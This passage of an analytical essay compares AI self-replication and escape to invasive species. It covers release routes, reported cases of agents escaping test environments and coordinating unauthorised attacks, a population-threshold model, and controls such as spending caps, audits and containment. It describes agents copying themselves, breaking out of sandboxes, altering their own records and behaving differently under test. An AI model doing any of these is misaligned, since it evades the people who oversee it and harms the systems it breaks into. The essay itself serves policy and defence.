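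Fewer tests have examined whether models copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were running a service under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service that the agent is supposed to maintain. A model that copies itself to keep a service running may only be carrying out its assigned task too aggressively. This matters little for prevention, because species carried in ballast water can be dangerous even though nobody meant to introduce them.

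### The routes out

Philip Hulme's six categories of biological pathway are a starting point for asking how such copies could get out. The routes in the table come mostly from research on AI, and matching them to biological categories is only an informal analogy.

| Route | Closest biological category | What would happen | Who could act first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Release | Somebody publishes weights, or launches an agent built to copy itself | Developers, and sites that host models |
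| Escape from tests or training | Escape | An agent meant to stay in a closed environment reaches outside systems | Developers and testing companies |
| Code carried in other software | Contaminant | Instructions or programs that spread themselves travel in software or documents that people want | Publishers and distributors of software |
| Standing connections | Corridor | An agent with lasting access to several organisations moves between them | Whoever grants the access |

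Publishing weights is more like selling a garden plant than releasing a fish into a lake, because a published model does nothing until somebody runs it. But it means that an agent no longer has to steal the weights to copy itself. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out that the model was available on a public website and downloaded it instead of copying it across. A person could also launch a self-copying agent on purpose, which Air and colleagues treat as a separate threat from an agent that copies itself on its own initiative.

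The clearest record of an escape dates from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test. According to Crawley and Tanaka, the agents had created a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, where they shared what they had discovered about vulnerabilities and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. Crawley and Tanaka point out that a population can grow in this way without copying, by recruiting agents that are already running, but they still say that nobody has observed a self-reinforcing takeoff.

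Air and colleagues mention another case, in which Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real security flaws and escaped a closed test environment. The model did not transfer its weights or replicate. In ecological terms, both cases are escapes without establishment. Like interceptions at a port, they show that a route exists but not how often agents use it.

There is less evidence for the other two routes. In 2024, researchers demonstrated a piece of text that spread from one AI application to another, but it carried instructions, not a model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers agents that stay connected to several organisations and can hand tasks to one another. It warns that if such agents began to copy themselves, no single party could shut them all down.

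Once copies were running on machines outside anyone's control, their further movement would be equivalent to unaided spread. Oceans, deserts and cold winters are often barriers to biological invaders, but Palisade's chain crossed from North America to Europe to Asia in an afternoon. Each country would therefore depend on the weakest controls anywhere.

### Safeguards at the source

The strongest lesson from wood packaging and ballast water is that a treatment can work against organisms nobody has identified. The equivalent for AI is to limit every agent, whether or not anyone thinks it is dangerous. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests capping an agent's resources, total spending and number of copies. Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own or launch themselves without supervision, and would run them in closed environments.

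One reason these rules may be easier to apply than ISPM 15 is that relatively few companies train the most capable models, whereas millions of pallets come from thousands of workshops. A spending cap also targets an agent's physical need for a server, because an agent that cannot pay for one has to find another way to get it.

The comparison's weak point is that pests do not try to outwit a treatment. Kilns fail because operators run them badly or because some insects tolerate the heat, while a closed test environment can also fail because the agent inside finds a flaw in it. Developers therefore need several barriers that fail for different reasons, since two environments built on the same software would share its flaws. The checks should also be outside the agent's reach. A company that holds the keys needed to make an agent's payments can stop them even if the agent controls its own machine.

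Source controls also come too late for published weights. The developer can delete its own copy but not those that others have downloaded, and users can alter a published model. Rana and Singh propose signed agents whose permission can be revoked, but this would work only on systems that check the signature. It would still be useful, because well-run services would refuse unsigned agents, much as a port refuses an unstamped pallet.

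### Screening, and barring what nobody has approved

A new AI model is easier to screen than a new plant in one way. A botanist may wait fifty years to learn whether a shrub becomes a weed, and plant assessors rely heavily on a species' record in other countries. A new model has no such record, but a tester can ask it to copy itself and see the result the same day.

Such tests are better at detecting an ability than at ruling one out. Müller and colleagues argue that testers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model did something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, a thousand test runs would miss it about 90% of the time. A million runs in ordinary use would produce about 100 such events. Unlike a shrub, a model might also behave differently if it could tell that it was being tested.

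Most of the unexpected attacks by organisms released for biological control were on plants that researchers had never tested. The equivalent untested cases in AI are combinations of a model with new tools, longer running times or more agents. Test results also go out of date quickly. Claude's success rate in Palisade's test rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, so a result for one version is a poor guide to the next.

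Some developers now give this ability less weight in their release decisions. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but stopped doing so in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. The companies may have good reasons, since copying requires broader skills that they test in other ways. But the decision is odd when the ability is improving so fast in Palisade's results.

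Under a permitted list, an agent could do only what someone had approved. Rana and Singh's ban on unsupervised self-deployment is a rule of this kind. It targets an activity instead of a named model, which avoids one problem with lists of species. The case for a permitted list is also stronger for AI than for pets, because officials may have years to ban a snake, while an AI copy can make another within an hour.

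The rule fails where no one can refuse entry. A country that bars an unapproved snake can search crates at its ports, but it has no comparable place to stop a model that someone abroad has published. The rule would also bind careful developers more than careless ones, just as import bans can leave the trade to smugglers. Companies that rent out computing power are probably a better place to apply it, because they bill their customers and could refuse agents that no identifiable person vouches for. Companies willing to take anonymous payments would weaken the rule, but a copy confined to those companies would have far fewer places to run.

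### Random checks, shared records and horizon scanning

An AI developer could copy New Zealand's exit surveys of air passengers by choosing finished runs at random and examining them thoroughly for contact with outside systems. In some ways this would be easier than searching luggage, because computers can record everything an agent does, reviewers can replay a run, and software can do much of the searching.

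Measuring leakage is difficult because the acceptable rate is so low. New Zealand can tolerate leakage of about 1% at its airports because most of the goods that get through carry no pest. Suppose one agent run in 100,000 reached an outside system at a company that carries out ten million runs a year. That would be 100 escapes a year, and reviewers would need to examine about 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one. An agent that altered its own records would make the rate look even lower, which is why Rana and Singh want independent logs of high-risk actions. Reviewers could test their methods by planting fake escapes in the records and counting how many they find.

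Shared incident records would help as pooled interception records do, by letting one company learn about a route before its own agents use it. They would also have the same flaw if companies published only the incidents. Nobody can calculate a rate from the Hugging Face case, for example, without knowing how many similar tests passed without trouble. A useful record would give the number of runs, the route the agents took, how long they went unnoticed and who noticed them. Rana and Singh would add lineage records for prompts, memories and modified models, so that investigators could trace a copy to its source, as genetic work has helped trace Florida's pythons.

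A record of a pest on a trade route stays useful for decades, but companies can repair a particular software flaw within days. The general route an AI used to copy itself is therefore worth publishing, and the details of the flaw can be published once everyone affected has fixed it.

Horizon scanning carries over well to AI. Experts who predicted which species would invade Britain mostly watched the Netherlands and France, and the equivalent for AI is to watch the most capable closed models. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, matched the success rate of GPT-5.4, a closed model. If this pattern continues, published models will soon be able to do what closed models can do now, perhaps within a year. Governments would then have much less time to prepare than the decade or so that Britain had for the Asian hornet.

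### Would fewer releases matter?

On a busy biological pathway, halving the arrivals may barely change the chance of an invasion. AI could differ, because in Crawley and Tanaka's model small groups may die out while large ones grow. This is the Allee effect again, but in the model it comes from collaboration instead of the search for a mate.

Suppose that each agent works alone. Let *q* be the chance that its attempt to add agents succeeds, *κ* the average number that a success adds, and *μ* the share of agents lost in the time an attempt takes. The population grows if *κq* is greater than *μ*, however many agents there are. If *N* agents work together and share what they find, their chance of success, *p*(*N*), rises with their number, and the population grows only if *κp*(*N*) is greater than *μ*. Crawley and Tanaka use the formula

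*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

where *N*₀ is the size of a group that somebody has tested, *p*₀ is that group's chance of success, and *β* measures how much extra agents help. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and *β* is 0.035. The group of 16 would shrink, but a group of more than about 463 would grow. The other rows apply the same formula to changed inputs.

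| Change to the example | Threshold size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 agents |
| The tested group succeeds 15% of the time | 90 agents |
| *β* doubles to 0.07 | 86 agents |
| Agents are lost a quarter faster | about 2,900 agents |

If the model is right, the size of the largest connected group matters more than the number of releases. Ten separate groups of 50 would all be expected to die out, while one group of 500 would grow. Cutting a release from 800 agents to 400 would prevent a takeoff, but cutting one from 8,000 to 4,000 would not. Small releases could still be harmful, because the model tracks averages and a small group could grow by chance. Groups could also find one another over a network more easily than beetles in distant warehouses find mates.

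The threshold is also less reassuring for AI than for insects. Pests usually arrive in small numbers, but an escape from a very large group of AI agents could start above the threshold. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups of agents on security tasks stop at 16. They recommend increasing group sizes gradually in controlled environments and re-estimating the threshold for each new model.

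This is a toy model, and it does not estimate how close current systems are to a threshold. It assumes that computing power never runs short and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. If either assumption is wrong, growth could slow or stop. The evidence that success rises with the number of agents comes from other tasks, such as reproducing software. The table is most useful for comparing policies. In this example, finding and shutting down agents a quarter faster raises the threshold more than sixfold, so detection could matter as much as preventing releases.

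### Hardware, cost and the sceptics' case

A capable model is cheap to copy but expensive to run. Palisade's smaller models each needed a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one needed two. Most computers that an agent might break into lack this hardware. Suitable machines are the agent's habitat, as hard surfaces are for zebra mussels, and they are expensive enough that their owners have a reason to notice when someone else is using them. An agent that rented chips instead would need a steady income. If a chip cost $2 an hour (an invented price), a copy using one chip would have to earn about $1,400 a month to keep running. In *Root Cause*, struct is also sceptical that the economics of replication would work.

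This is a good argument against rapid, unlimited spread today, but the limit is loosening. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on one chip than its larger relative did on two. Copies also don't all have to be running. Weights stored on an ordinary disk need no special chip and could sit unnoticed, like weed seeds dormant in soil, until someone or something ran them.

Boudry's argument from computer viruses is about harm more than spread. Virus writers and defenders have been competing for decades without a catastrophe, and he expects the same of escaped AI, partly because defenders will have capable AI too. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison is reasonable, but the agents in Palisade's test looked for new flaws by themselves, which ordinary computer viruses do not do. Even if Boudry is right, a government might think prevention worthwhile, because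 an invader can do great damage without ending the world, as the zebra mussel has.

### Preparing a response

Prevention will sometimes fail, and countries that have removed invasive species mostly did so early, using plans agreed beforehand. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that work on AI safety has neglected how to respond when prevention fails. He divides the response into containment, which cuts off what the system needs to operate, and neutralisation, which removes the threat before containment is lifted. Lifting containment too soon would let hidden copies start again, as weeds regrow from seed after a single season of spraying.

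Containment would target data centres, networks and, in the worst cases, power supplies. For accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a system is actively resisting, he proposes increasingly severe authorised steps. The circuit breakers are easier to justify now because they cost little and also help with ordinary failures. Shutting down a national network would itself do enormous harm, so governments need to decide beforehand who may order it and on what evidence.

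His framework deliberately leaves out detection, which has often decided the outcome in biosecurity, as it did with New Zealand's fruit flies and Australia's varroa mites. The AI equivalent of a trap network might be decoy servers that record any agent that breaks in, together with reports from cloud companies of unexplained use of their chips. Companies and governments could build and test both before any population of self-replicating AI exists. Repeatedly finding nothing with them would be better evidence that there is no such population than the present lack of reports.
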